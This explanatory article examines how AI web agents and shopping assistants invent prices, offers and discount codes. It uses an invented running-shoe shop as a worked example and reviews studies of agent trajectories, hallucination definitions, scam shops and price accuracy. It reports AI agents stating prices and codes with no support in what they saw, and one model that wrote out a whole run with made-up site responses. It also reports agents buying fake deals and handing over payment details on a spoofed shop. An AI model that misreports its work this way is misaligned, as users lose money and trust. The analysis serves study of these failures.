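# Invented prices, offers, discount codes and page content in the answers of AI web agents

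## Web agents and what their answers rest on

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a task on websites by searching, reading, clicking and typing, and then reports back to the user. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, makes the decisions, and ordinary software carries them out in a browser. People use web agents to compare products, fill in forms, look up figures and, increasingly, shop. Sometimes the agent's report includes a price, an offer, a discount code or a supposed quote from an article that did not appear on any page it saw, or describes a step it never took. A fabrication is a claim that the agent states as fact when nothing it saw or did during the task supports it.

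Consumer web agents are recent. OpenAI released Operator as a research preview in January 2025. Its model interprets screenshots and uses a cursor and keyboard in a browser to order groceries or buy tickets for the user, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). ChatGPT agent followed six months later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says it combined Operator with "deep research", a tool that searches in many steps and writes up what it finds. On 13 November 2026 the company added a wallet that agents can pay with. The user sees the seller, the items and the total before confirming, as InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026) reported.

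A user might ask such an agent, "Find me a working discount code for the £100 running shoes at Tarnside Running, and tell me the final price." Both the request and the shop are invented.

### How an agent works through a task

The agent works in a loop. At each step, the software sends the model an observation of the current page, such as a screenshot, the page's text or its code. The model picks one action from a fixed list, such as clicking a point or typing some words. The software performs the action and sends an observation of the resulting page. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a text-based version, in which the model gets an outline of the page's elements, the page's address, the user's instruction and the previous action. The loop ends when the model issues a stop action with a final answer or the agent reaches the step limit.

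*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes in more detail a screenshot-based agent that came second in a 2026 contest on live websites. At each step, the model receives the task, the permitted actions, the full text of its earlier thoughts and actions, and the five most recent screenshots. It replies with one thought and one action, and a run lasts at most 80 steps or half an hour. By step 8 of the shoe task, the model no longer receives the screenshot from step 3, so it has a price from that screenshot only if it wrote the price down. The model finishes by issuing a command that contains its answer as free text. Han instructs the model to do this only when the answer is visible on the current screen, but the command accepts any text.

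Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, put the loop in formal terms. The website has a true state sₜ, which the agent never receives whole. The agent holds a belief state bₜ, its own running picture of the site, and works from that and the user's goal g:

- it forms a plan, pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g);
- it turns the plan into an action, aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ);
- it receives an observation oₜ₊₁, a partial view of the new state, and updates bₜ to bₜ₊₁.

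The first two lines do not include the true state sₜ. An agent plans and acts on its picture of the shop, and that picture can contain items that did not come from any observation.

Observations also omit some page content. Han found dropdown menus that don't appear in screenshots because the browser draws them outside the page, and chart values that appear only when the cursor hovers over them. Some sites use custom fonts to hide digits, so a number is legible on screen but meaningless in the page's text. On one site, only 3.5% of a line was scrambled, but that part contained the figure the task required.

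### Three kinds of system that give people prices

A search assistant is a chatbot that acts for the person asking a question. It looks up pages to find an answer but does not operate them. In *AX is the New AEO*, Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) put buyer questions about 1,056 businesses to four set-ups that searched the web and fetched pages, 37,927 runs in all. Their employer has a stake in the subject because it scores websites on how readable they are to AI systems. The researchers note that most systems of this sort do not run a page's scripts, so a price that a script inserts after loading may never reach the model. A search assistant can find a code for the running shoes on a coupon site but cannot test it in a shopping basket.

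A web agent acts for the user on websites that other people own, and the owners may object. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that some online shops accept agents that buy for consumers, while others, including Amazon, block them. Amazon has a commercial reason to resist, since PYMNTS's *Amazon Positions Alexa for Shopping to Counter Third-Party Agents* (2026) points out that agents shopping for their users could threaten its place as the first stop for shoppers. When a shop blocks an agent, the agent must get its price from another site or go without one.

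A store chatbot acts for the business that runs it, answering customers on the business's own site. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) reports that retailers' motive is to retain customers and drive sales. If Tarnside's chatbot offers 15% off, the offer comes from the party that would have to honour it, whereas Tarnside may know nothing about the same discount when a web agent reports it.

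Some products fit more than one category. ChatGPT agent can answer one question by reading search results and the next by filling a shopping basket, so it is useful to classify a system by what it did in a given run.

### The trajectory and model memory

A final answer can draw on two sources of information. One is the trajectory, the full record of a run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) writes it as (o₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, …, aₙ, oₙ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The other source is model memory, what the language model retains from training. A model trained on a large part of the web has processed thousands of shop pages, so it can produce a normal price for running shoes, the usual size of a first-order discount, and a plausible code such as WELCOME10 without getting any of them from Tarnside today.

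The finished text does not show whether a given claim came from the page or from the model's training data. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, argue that where the two overlap, a model can produce the same words by reading or by recalling. They compared nine versions of open models with and without a document in the input. Differences in the models' internal states could often reveal whether the document had been in the training data, while features of the output text added almost nothing. Their method detects earlier exposure, which makes recall possible, but it cannot prove that the model recalled any particular sentence.

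A citation does not show that a model took its answer from the cited passage either. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took questions that a model had answered with a value also present in the supplied passages, typically a date. They changed that value to a false one everywhere in the passages and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims tested came from memory. No single figure deserves much weight, because the rate depends on the size of the change. For one model, it rose from 4.6% when dates moved by a few years to 16.3% when they moved by more than a century. The more telling result is that in the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as the claims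 taken from the passages, although the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage.

The user could ask the model where a claim came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models answer this question. They had a model answer from a one-sentence document, deleted or swapped the document in the model's working state, and then asked for the source. The model's reply about the source never changed. It did change when they copied in the internal state left by the question and answer of another run with identical wording, and in every eligible case it then matched that other run. So the model's reply drew on a trace left over from answering, and the model did not check the document again. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether such replies are generally accurate. Asking an agent whether it really saw a price does not by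 itself make it reopen the page.

When answering buyer questions, current systems appear to rely on memory much less than earlier ones did. Finder and colleagues put 90 such questions to successive OpenAI models, with web tools available but optional, and had another model judge each answer. The share built from memory fell from 52% with gpt-4.1 to 14% with gpt-5.6. In their four search-and-fetch set-ups, where it was measured differently, the share was 7–10%. This last figure is best read as a minimum, because the judge counted a passage as memory only when nothing retrieved could have supplied it, so anything the model both remembered and fetched counted as retrieved. The 7–10% has no visible backing, and would include any fabrications along with a good deal of harmless general advice.

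*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model could answer 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a well-known test of difficult web research, with every tool switched off and four attempts per question. More than half of the agents' search queries started from ideas in the model's own reasoning rather than from anything they had retrieved. On new questions that depended on facts less than 90 days old, every model scored below 2% without tools. Models can therefore answer many questions from memory if the information was online when they were trained, but very few about more recent facts.

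Han's logs contain two cases where the model relied entirely on memory. In one, an early version of the agent did so after meeting a CAPTCHA, the puzzle sites use to keep out automated visitors. In the other, the model wrote out a whole run in a single reply, including made-up responses from the website, and submitted an answer at step 1 without having received any of the data. Only what the browser returns counts as an observation, even if the model's own text resembles one.

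People can also fill gaps with plausible details. When Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft had human annotators judge agents' runs, one annotator at first gave credit for a list of services at UPS parcel points because they sounded like normal UPS services. The annotator then went back to the screenshots, found none of the services there, and admitted to having filled gaps with "'likely true' background knowledge".

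### Why prices and codes leave no room for a good guess

For many questions, a likely answer is good enough. A model that has never opened Tarnside's site can correctly say that running shoes need replacing after several hundred miles. Prices and discount codes are different, partly because they must be exact. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but a shop will reject a code with one wrong character. A six-character code made of letters and digits has 36⁶ possible combinations, about 2.2 billion. Many shops use guessable words instead, but a guess must still match a current promotion.

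Web agents can miscopy a code even when it is on the page. OpenAI found in January 2025 that Operator misread random-looking strings such as Bitcoin addresses because it read them visually from the screen, where a person would copy and paste. In ten attempts to report the first 60 letters of a virus's genetic sequence, it reached the right page every time but never reported the letters correctly. Newer models read screens better, but a shopper whose code is rejected at checkout still can't tell from the rejection whether the agent misread the code or invented it.

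A price can also depend on who is buying and when. One of the tasks in Rosset and colleagues' work asks what it costs to choose a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, leaving on 24 November and returning on the 27th. That price appears only during the booking process, for those flights on those dates. The agent got full marks for running the right search and identifying the direct flights, but only one point out of four for reporting the cost. Shoe prices can likewise vary by country, by day, by whether the customer has logged in and by what else is in the basket, and a flash sale can end within hours.

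Such facts also go out of date quickly. *LiveBrowseComp* left out any question whose answer might change within 90 days, so its result of under 2% comes from recent but stable facts. Those facts were also deliberately obscure, which lowers the score. Of the 100 public tasks Han worked with, 13 had official answers that no longer matched the live site or that rested on a different definition. Someone who checks an agent's reported price a week later may find a different one, and only the trajectory can show whether the agent was right at the time.

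Web agents answer pricing questions much more accurately when they rely only on the business's own site. Finder and colleagues compared answers about the same business, produced by the same set-up for the same type of question. On pricing, answers based only on the business's own pages scored 60.4% for accuracy, against 36.9% for the rest. Most of the failures were omissions. Across all question types, the share of facts left out rose from 29% to 45% when answers drew on other sources, while the share stated wrongly rose only from 4% to 6%. The study covered largely software firms and online businesses, many with published price plans, which change less often than retail sale prices.

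### What the agent would have to see

To answer the Tarnside request truthfully, the agent would need these observations in its trajectory:

1. The product page on Tarnside's own site, for the user's country and shoe size, showing £100 now. The user's message already contains that figure, so an agent could repeat it without ever opening the shop.
2. The code itself, letter for letter, with its terms: the expiry date, any excluded brands, any minimum spend, and whether it is for new customers only.
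3. The basket with the shoes in it and the code entered, and the shop's response accepting it. Nothing short of this shows that the code works. An agent that guessed a code and watched the shop accept it would have better grounds than one that copied a code from a coupon site and never tried it.
4. The total at checkout after discount, delivery and tax, for the user's address and account.

The last item is easy to skip because the sum looks simple. Suppose the code RUN15 takes 15% off, and Tarnside charges £4.99 for delivery on orders under £90. The code brings the £100 shoes down to £85, so they no longer qualify for free delivery and the final price is £89.99. An agent that never opened the basket would take 15% off £100 and report £85. It could write "Use RUN15 for 15% off; you'll pay £85" after a careful visit to a shop with free delivery or after a CAPTCHA stopped it at step 2, so the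 wording doesn't show whether it checked the price.

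## What counts as fabrication and what is a different error

A web agent's claim is a fabrication if the agent had no grounds for it, even if the claim later proves correct. A discount code that the agent made up is therefore a fabrication even if it turns out to work. If the agent copies a code exactly as a page shows it and the code is wrong, that is a different error.

Suppose a CAPTCHA blocks the agent from Tarnside's shop, but the agent still reports, "WELCOME10 takes 10% off." The code happens to work, and the user saves £10. The agent still fabricated it, because it had no more reason to name WELCOME10 than HELLO10 or SPRING10. The same guess would probably fail at the next shop.

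*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for AI agents that do legal work, relies on the same distinction. It classifies errors of law separately from errors in the agent's procedure, whereas most legal tests score only the final answer. The separation matters because an agent can reach a correct answer by an unsound procedure, or a wrong one through steps that look orderly.

Identifying fabrication also requires a rule for what backs a claim. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents in industrial work, has a usable rule that every entity, value and claim must either appear in the evidence or follow from it. In symbols, this is g ⊨ E, where g is what the agent produced at a given step and E is the evidence it had by then. Under this rule, an agent can add a delivery charge to a price and report a total that no page displayed.

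A checker has to apply this rule to each claim separately. If an agent says "I found a working code, RUN20, for 20% off", a coupon page can support the code and the percentage, but only Tarnside's checkout can confirm that the code works. An annotator who judged runs for Rosset and colleagues met the same problem in a house-cleaning task. The agent had set a "weekly" filter on one platform, then recommended a cleaner from a different source, and nothing there confirmed that this cleaner offered weekly visits. The annotator at first accepted the filter as proof that the cleaner did.

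### The five evidence categories

In their April 2026 paper on verifiers, Rosset and colleagues compare an agent's claims with the screenshots from its run and sort them into five categories. Three count as failures:

- **Contradiction.** The screenshots show one thing and the agent claims the opposite. A booking calendar is on the screen, and the agent says that the business has no booking system.
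- **Fabrication.** The claim has "zero evidentiary basis". Their example is a price that appears in no screenshot.
- **Omission.** The agent did not look at everything it needed. Asked for the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, it checked the Central Division and never opened the Pacific Division.

The remaining two count as successes:

- **Supported inference from absence.** No page the agent visited shows any way to book, and the agent reports that the business has no online booking.
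- **Visual confirmation without explicit statement.** The user wants female cardiologists. The agent lists some without mentioning their sex, but the photographs in the screenshots confirm it.

Contradiction and fabrication can produce identical answers. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, when the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. Rosset and colleagues class this as a contradiction because the right figure was on the agent's screen. If the agent had never opened the abstract, the same sentence would have been a fabrication. The distinction matters because developers need to fix contradictions by making the agent read more accurately, and fabrications by making it say when it has nothing to read.

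Misreadings are harder to classify. Rosset and colleagues' longer list of error types includes misinterpreting a page under hallucination, as a kind of contradiction, and "misreading" under a different heading, as a kind of computational mistake. An agent that reads £109 as £100 could be making either error, so a hallucination count based on the list depends partly on how the person or program applying it classifies such cases.

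The border between omission and supported inference depends on whether the missing thing is "commonly known to exist", which can't be determined from a screenshot. Someone who thinks nearly every online shop has discount codes will call "Tarnside has no codes" an omission, but someone who thinks small running shops seldom have them may accept it as a fair inference after a thorough search.

While developing their verifier, Rosset and colleagues found that it failed runs over trifles, such as an agent's unsupported remark that most courses on the teaching site Coursera can be audited for free. They responded with a rule that separates nitpicks from critical failures. The rule is reasonable for background remarks that most people would accept as common knowledge, but it is risky for anything specific, as the annotator who credited an agent with "normal" UPS services discovered. A shop's price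 or discount code on a given day is never common knowledge, so the rule should not excuse an unsupported one.

### Two rival definitions

Researchers usually call these errors "hallucinations", a word whose meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was factually correct. As chatbots began answering questions without a source document, the word came to mean false content.

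Their own proposal, first released in December 2025, aims to cover all these uses. Whoever tests a model must specify three things:

- a reference world W = (S, H, R), made up of possible states S, possible histories of interaction H, and rules R about which combinations are allowed;
- a view function V(W, x), which picks out the part of that world relevant to the input x;
- a conflict policy P, which says which source wins when two disagree.

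Together these give a truth function T(x, c), which labels each separate claim c as true, false or unknown. An output is a hallucination if T labels at least one of its claims false.

For the running shoes, the natural reference world is Tarnside's live shop, where the checkout overrides any coupon page. By that standard, WELCOME10 is not a hallucination, because the code happens to work even though the agent made it up. An expired code that the agent copied accurately from a coupon page is a hallucination, because it no longer works. A definition based on support would count the made-up code as a hallucination but not the copied one.

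The disagreement remains even when the trajectory is the reference world. If no page showed WELCOME10, the code's status is unknown, and unknown claims do not count. The same happens in one of the paper's worked examples, where a model's answer gives Freedstadt as the capital of Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film, and two million as its population. According to the retrieved document, Freedonia has no real capital, so the capital is false. The document gives no population, so Liu and colleagues label that figure "unknown", although it is a fabrication by the test of support.

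A tester could adjust the framework to catch the invented code in two ways, but each has a drawback. The first is to add a rule that the record is complete, so that anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues treat the article as a complete account of events in their summarization example. But an agent sees only a few pages of a shop, so every fact on the unopened pages would count as false. The second is to judge what the agent says about its own run, which the framework permits because it allows for histories of interaction. "I found WELCOME10 on Tarnside's site" is false if the trajectory contains no page from that site with the code. This check would miss an invented code that the agent gives without naming a source.

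The framework's strength is that it forces testers to say what they count as true. Liu and colleagues point out that without this, a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is hard to interpret. The framework also usefully distinguishes hedged statements from definite ones. For example, a checker should treat "Shops often accept WELCOME10" and "Tarnside accepts WELCOME10" as different claims.

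*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent's action, including any message it sends, as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or the current observations. In one case, an agent was asking a colleague to approve deleting some code repositories when an unexpected question came up. It answered "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in anything it had received. The paper's definition and the test of support agree on this case.

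Definitions differ on whether to include actions that tell the user nothing. Zhang and colleagues count both repeating a finished step and clicking a button that doesn't exist as hallucinations. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines an error of the second kind. Asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, a model tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the page's available elements, when it could have clicked "Shop". Such an error may waste a step or make the task fail, but it doesn't give the user a false price.

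Some papers use "hallucination" more broadly. *WebRetriever* (2026) applies it to an agent's unnecessary click to find the score of Stephen Curry's latest basketball game, which was already on the screen. A hallucination rate that includes such clicks is a poor measure of how often agents invent prices.

Zhang and colleagues describe hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, and wrong actions as those that lead to an unwanted or failed outcome. By that definition, a guessed discount code that works is not a hallucination, even though nothing the agent received supports it. Their test avoids this problem because it does not score whether a guess would later have worked. They freeze a run just before a risky decision, have a model choose the next action, and have a second model judge whether that action fits the context.

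Their definition also treats the user's instructions as part of the context. An agent that repeats the £100 from the user's own message is faithful in this sense, even if it never opened Tarnside's site. But the user's message is weak evidence of what Tarnside charges today, and an agent that presents the figure as a finding claims more than it knows.

### False pages, old pages and bad sums

The error people most easily mistake for fabrication is the relayed falsehood, where the agent accurately repeats false or outdated information from a page. The security company F-Secure describes one in an undated account of its own test. A tester saw an advertisement on a news site for a green sweater with sheep on it, then described it to ChatGPT and gave part of the shop's name. ChatGPT found the shop and reported a price of $59.99, down from $199, in a "70% OFF RETIREMENT SALE" with only six left.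 It also mentioned some negative reviews and suggested paying by credit card. A scammer had made up the sale and ChatGPT repeated the claim, so a better memory or a stricter ban on guessing would not have prevented the error.

Search assistants send people to such shops fairly often. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study in which the firm Podqi asked assistants about 151 brands. Risky sites, including impersonators of real retailers and sellers of knock-offs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and 9% warned the shopper away. These errors are failures to judge a source rather than fabrications, because the sites exist and can take a shopper's money.

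An agent with a payment method can also act on false information on a web page. Researchers at the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart site, opened it in Perplexity's AI browser Comet and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. According to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*, Comet ignored an odd logo and web address, completed the purchase and handed over financial details. This early test took place when Comet was the only widely available browser of its kind.

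The problem persisted in a much larger test, which Manic (2026) described on 25 November in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. Nine AI models made 6,156 Christmas shopping runs, and in 37% of them the model bought a deal that was plainly fake. Only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of runs (684), the other eight bought a fake deal about 42% of the time on average.

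The 37% figure is not a fabrication rate. Manic's test included a fake deal for the models to find, so a model could buy it and still report the seller, item and price accurately. A model that never invents anything could therefore do badly on the test. Claude Opus's clean record there is also no evidence about whether it makes up discount codes.

Old information can be either a relayed falsehood or a fabrication, depending on where the agent got it, though it looks the same to the user. If a comparison site still lists last month's price and the agent copies it, the agent has relayed a falsehood. If the agent opens no page and gives last year's price from the model's training data, it has fabricated the claim, even though the price was once correct.

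Someone who checks only the prices cannot tell these cases apart. In November 2025, the consumer organisation Which? asked assistants about a Tefal air fryer. One named Amazon and Tefal as cheaper sellers but quoted prices £20 above the real ones, according to Which?'s *Can you get a good deal using AI this Black Friday?*. An old page, a misreading or a guess could explain the £20 difference. Perplexity gave a correct discount code for Tefal's own site, along with a wrong deal. The correct code doesn't show that Perplexity read it anywhere, though a lucky guess seems unlikely.

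One system's fabrication can also become another's relayed falsehood. SimplyCodes, a coupon company and therefore not a neutral source, describes a loop in which AI systems invent codes, forums and content farms publish them, and later models pick them up. This loop should be treated as plausible rather than measured, but it shows why the label has to apply to a claim in a particular run. The same invalid code is a fabrication when a system makes it up and a relayed falsehood when a system copies it from a forum.

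Arithmetic slips are another kind of error, in which the agent has all the information it needs but still gets the answer wrong. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to find the member of Nsync or the Backstreet Boys with the longest surname. It chose Timberlake, with ten letters, over Kirkpatrick, with eleven, which they class as a computation error. Under the rule in *Beyond Final Answers*, a wrong total is a hallucination, because it neither appears in the evidence nor follows from it. A separate label is more useful, since anyone with the trajectory can redo the sum and correct it. The label should not cover an agent that leaves delivery out of a total because it never opened the basket. That agent was missing an observation it needed for the sum.

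### The running shoes again

The table applies three definitions to eight possible answers about the shoes at Tarnside. As before, RUN15 takes 15% off the £100 price, and delivery costs £4.99 on orders under £90. For Liu and colleagues, the reference world is the live shop. For Zhang and colleagues, the final answer counts as the agent's last action.

| What the agent did | What it reported | By support | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
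|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied RUN20 from a coupon page with no expiry date; the code has expired | "RUN20 takes 20% off" | Relayed falsehood | Hallucination | Faithful |
| Guessed WELCOME10 and never tried it; it happens to work | "WELCOME10 takes 10% off" | Fabrication | No hallucination | Unfaithful |
| Guessed WELCOME10, tried it at checkout and saw £10 come off | "WELCOME10 takes 10% off" | Supported | No hallucination | Faithful |
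| Guessed WELCOME10, tried it at checkout and saw the shop reject it | "WELCOME10 takes 10% off" | Contradiction | Hallucination | Unfaithful |
| Saw the price, the discount and the delivery terms, and worked out the total | "You'll pay £89.99" | Supported | No hallucination | Faithful |
| Saw the same figures and added them up wrongly | "You'll pay £88.99" | Arithmetic slip | Hallucination | Wrong, but not a hallucination |
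| Remembered an old delivery charge from training and opened no page | "Delivery costs £3.99" | Fabrication | Hallucination | Unfaithful |
| Ran one search and found no code, though RUN15 exists | "No code exists" | Omission | Hallucination | Unclear |

How to classify the expired code depends on what the coupon page showed. If the page gave an expiry date in the past and the agent presented the code as current, the answer contradicts the trajectory. If the agent said that the code works, it was repeating a falsehood if a banner on the page read "verified today", but adding the claim itself if there was no banner.

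An agent can honestly search for a discount code by guessing one and trying it. It makes no claim to the user when it types WELCOME10 into a box, and the shop's response is an observation like any other. The guess becomes a fabrication only if the agent reports the code before seeing the shop's response.

The £89.99 total is reliable only if the figures used to calculate it are. If the agent saw the 15% discount on a coupon page but never entered the code, it can say only that the user will pay £89.99 if RUN15 works. Once the agent has seen the shop accept the code, it can drop that condition, even if it leaves before the page showing the total loads.

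"No code exists" is a claim about every code Tarnside has issued, so one search can't support it, even if Tarnside really has no codes. Rosset and colleagues would most likely call it an omission, given how common such codes are. Zhang and colleagues give no clear answer, because the claim conflicts with nothing the agent saw and may come from poor planning. The agent could avoid the problem by writing, "I ran one search and found no code," which is an abstention that the trajectory fully supports.

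An answer can also rest on an invented premise about the user. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, defines hallucination as adding unsupported content, including requirements as well as facts. In its example, an agent decides on its own that a program should silently drop duplicate refund requests. A shopping agent does something similar if it assumes that the user is a student and reports Tarnside's student price. The price matches the page, but nothing suggests that this user qualifies for it.

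### Do shoppers care about support?

A good objection to defining fabrication by lack of support is that shoppers want codes that work. The user given WELCOME10 saves £10 by luck, while the user given the faithfully copied RUN20 saves nothing, yet this definition faults only the first agent. Rosset and colleagues partly share this concern for results, since they count a run as successful if a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that such a user would not forgive a hallucination, but a shopper who has just saved £10 might well forgive one.

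The main reply is that when the agent delivers its answer, neither the user nor a program checking the answer knows whether the code works. They have at most the trajectory. Suppose that one guessed code in twenty works. Of 100 shoppers who receive guesses, 5 save money and 95 have their code rejected, but nothing distinguishes the two groups at delivery. Checking whether the trajectory supports each code catches all 100 guesses. The only way to identify the 5 working codes before delivery is to enter the codes at checkout, which adds an observation to the trajectory and so gives the agent more support for its answer.

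An agent's answers can be judged by whether they are true when someone already knows the correct answer, as in a benchmark built on fixed facts, or after the shopper has tried the code. Even then, the results are a poor predictor of how an agent that guesses will perform elsewhere. It could score well because the test happened to use shops with predictable codes, then fail at shops without them.

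The objection does show that support is not enough. A page supported the sweater's price, but the shop was a scam. A supported claim is only as reliable as the page behind it, so a shopper also needs to know which page the agent used and whether it tested what it found. "A coupon site lists RUN20 for 20% off, but I haven't tried it at checkout" is true even if the code doesn't work, and the user can see that the code still needs testing.

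## Invented prices, offers and discount codes

Finding out whether an AI system invented a price requires checking what the system read before it answered. Most recent studies of AI shopping answers instead compare an answer with the seller's own page or with other assistants' answers. These comparisons show how often assistants state a price, disagree or make a mistake, but not where the price came from. Most of the studies also test search assistants rather than web agents, and several come from companies that sell a related service.

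### Prices for sites that show none

BeSeenByAI, a company that helps businesses get their sites cited by AI systems, ran the most direct test. Its researchers first audited 1,101 pricing pages and found that 32.8% showed no price to an automated reader, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). About four in ten of those pages left the price out on purpose, because the business quotes on a sales call or charges by usage or number of users. The rest did so by accident, usually because the page contained no usable price and less often because a script loaded the price too late for a simple reader to receive it.

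The researchers then took 136 websites that showed no price anywhere and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, how much each brand cost. The assistants stated a price in 78.5% of responses, compared with 96.7% for a control group of 50 pages that did show a price. The researchers ran the test only once.

The 78.5% is not a fabrication rate, because a price that a company leaves off its own site may appear elsewhere. Suppose Tarnside also offers coaching and gives the price only by phone, but a customer has written in a review that it costs £40 a month. An assistant that reports £40 from the review has not invented the price, even if the fee has since risen.

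Assistants and agents do look beyond a brand's own site. In BeSeenByAI's test, 34% of answers did not cite the brand's domain, and review and comparison sites such as G2 and Capterra made up about a quarter of the outside citations. In a June 2026 study, David Kaufman, founder of the firm Siteline, had a simulated Claude agent research the prices of 100 leading business software products. PPC Land reports that the agent met access errors in nearly a third of runs, and that in many of those runs it then took prices from third-party blogs. Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns* points out that such pages may be out of date. According to the research firm Forrester, an agent won't submit a form to get a quote, so when it meets a "contact us" button it goes to other sites, where it may find a rough estimate or a misleading claim on a forum.

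Outside sources may not explain all of these prices. If 34% of BeSeenByAI's answers did not cite the brand's own domain, about 66% did. Assuming that this figure and the 78.5% cover the same responses, at least 44% of responses stated a price while citing a site that showed none. Some of these may also have cited an outside page that gave the price. Where a response cited only the brand's site, the price may well have been invented, but the published figures don't separate these cases.

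An assistant can cite a pricing page that contains no price. The newsletter Growth Unhinged looked at which pages assistants cite when people ask what software costs. The pricing page of Personio, which sells personnel software, ranked well above the median for citations, although it lists plans without prices. Readers therefore still have to check that a cited page gives the price.

Estimates of how much assistants rely on outside pages depend on what a study counts. Growth Unhinged found that the company's own pricing page came first in only 12% of responses, although ChatGPT put it first 38% of the time. AIBuilder Marketplace's *Who do AI engines cite for software pricing?* (2026) found that 62 of 73 citations (85%) led to the vendor's own site. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second study counted every citation instead of only the top one and used just 20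 answers, all from ChatGPT.

### What the 38 conflicts turned out to be

BeSeenByAI also compared the assistants' answers with one another. The assistants gave different numbers for 39.2% of the sites where a comparison was possible. That was 38 sites, so the comparison must have covered about 97. The researchers checked all 38 by hand.

| What the hand check found | Cases | Could a fabricated price explain it? |
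|---|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 | Possible, but both numbers may be right |
| Wrong number for the right company | 10 | Yes, as could an old page or a misreading |
| A different business with the same name | 6 | Less likely, since the price may be real for the other business |
| Effectively identical figures | 4 | Nothing to explain |
| An error in the researchers' own data | 1 | Nothing to explain |

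More than half of the conflicts were therefore not clear errors by an assistant. The 16 clear errors equal about 16% of the comparable sites, and the ten wrong numbers for the right company equal about 10%. The researchers must have had another source for the true price to call a number wrong when the company publishes no price, but The News International does not identify that source.

The ten cases don't set an upper limit on fabrication either. Two assistants could make up the same plausible figure without producing a conflict, and if only one assistant named a price for a site, there was nothing to compare it with. But all ten cases could also have come from outdated pages. Ben Pines, a co-founder of BeSeenByAI, lists outdated pages, third-party sites, competitors and "plain hallucinations" as sources of wrong prices, but his company's test can't show how much each contributes.

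Pines advises shoppers to ask the chatbot where its number came from and then look for it on the brand's pricing page. The second step is the useful one, because the models Afendulev and colleagues studied did not go back to the document when asked for a source. Pines said "Brands" should fix the problem, and brands are his company's customers. The data partly support his answer, since disagreements between the assistants were about six times less common where a price was clearly visible.

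A smaller test shows how a price can be missing from a page without being wrong. On 1 December 2026, AIBuilder Marketplace, a software marketplace, compared every amount in ChatGPT's answers about 20 business tools with the vendor's pricing page as captured that morning. Using same-day captures avoids the common problem of prices changing between the answer and the check. *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) reports that, of the 17 answers that could be assessed, eight gave only amounts that were on the page, eight gave at least one amount that was not, and one matched only in a different currency.

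An answer was counted as not matching the page if even one of its amounts was not there. For the web host Kinsta, ChatGPT gave nine amounts that were on the page and one, $675, that was not. For HubSpot, which sells marketing software, twelve amounts in the answer were not on the page. AIBuilder Marketplace does not call any of these amounts errors, because an amount may come from a help article or another region's price list, or from dividing an annual price by twelve.

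### How "conflict" became "wrong 86% of the time"

In September 2026, the startup Product.ai published a larger study of shopping answers. The company checks product claims against evidence, so it gains if people doubt what chatbots tell them. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), Product.ai put 220 questions about goods such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each version every question five times and collected 8,794 of the 8,800 possible responses.

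The responses to 86% of the questions contained a repeatable factual conflict, meaning a contradiction over an easily checked detail. However, 85% of the 913 price answers that Product.ai could verify matched the current listed price.

These results are compatible because the 86% is a share of questions and the 85% is a share of answers. Suppose seven of the eight versions give the right price for a vacuum cleaner all five times, and the eighth gives last year's price all five times. The question counts as a conflict, although 35 of the 40 answers are correct.

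If each question asks for one price, each of the eight versions has an 85% chance of knowing it, and the versions make mistakes independently, all eight will be right about 27% of the time (0.85⁸). About 73% of questions will then contain a conflict. Real answers contain several facts each, which raises the figure further. This rough estimate fits Product.ai's finding of a conflict on 75% of simple factual questions and 97% of questions that compared two products.

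News coverage did not preserve this distinction. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, an article for the technology site Tech.co, put "Wrong 86% of the Time" in the headline and wrote that answers to comparison questions were incorrect 97% of the time, although the article's opening summary correctly describes the 86% as a factual conflict. Three weeks later, in its report on BeSeenByAI, The News International made a different claim, that 86% of queries had produced "an identical factual dispute" in all four services. The same study could also have supported a more favourable headline, "AI gets prices right 85% of the time".

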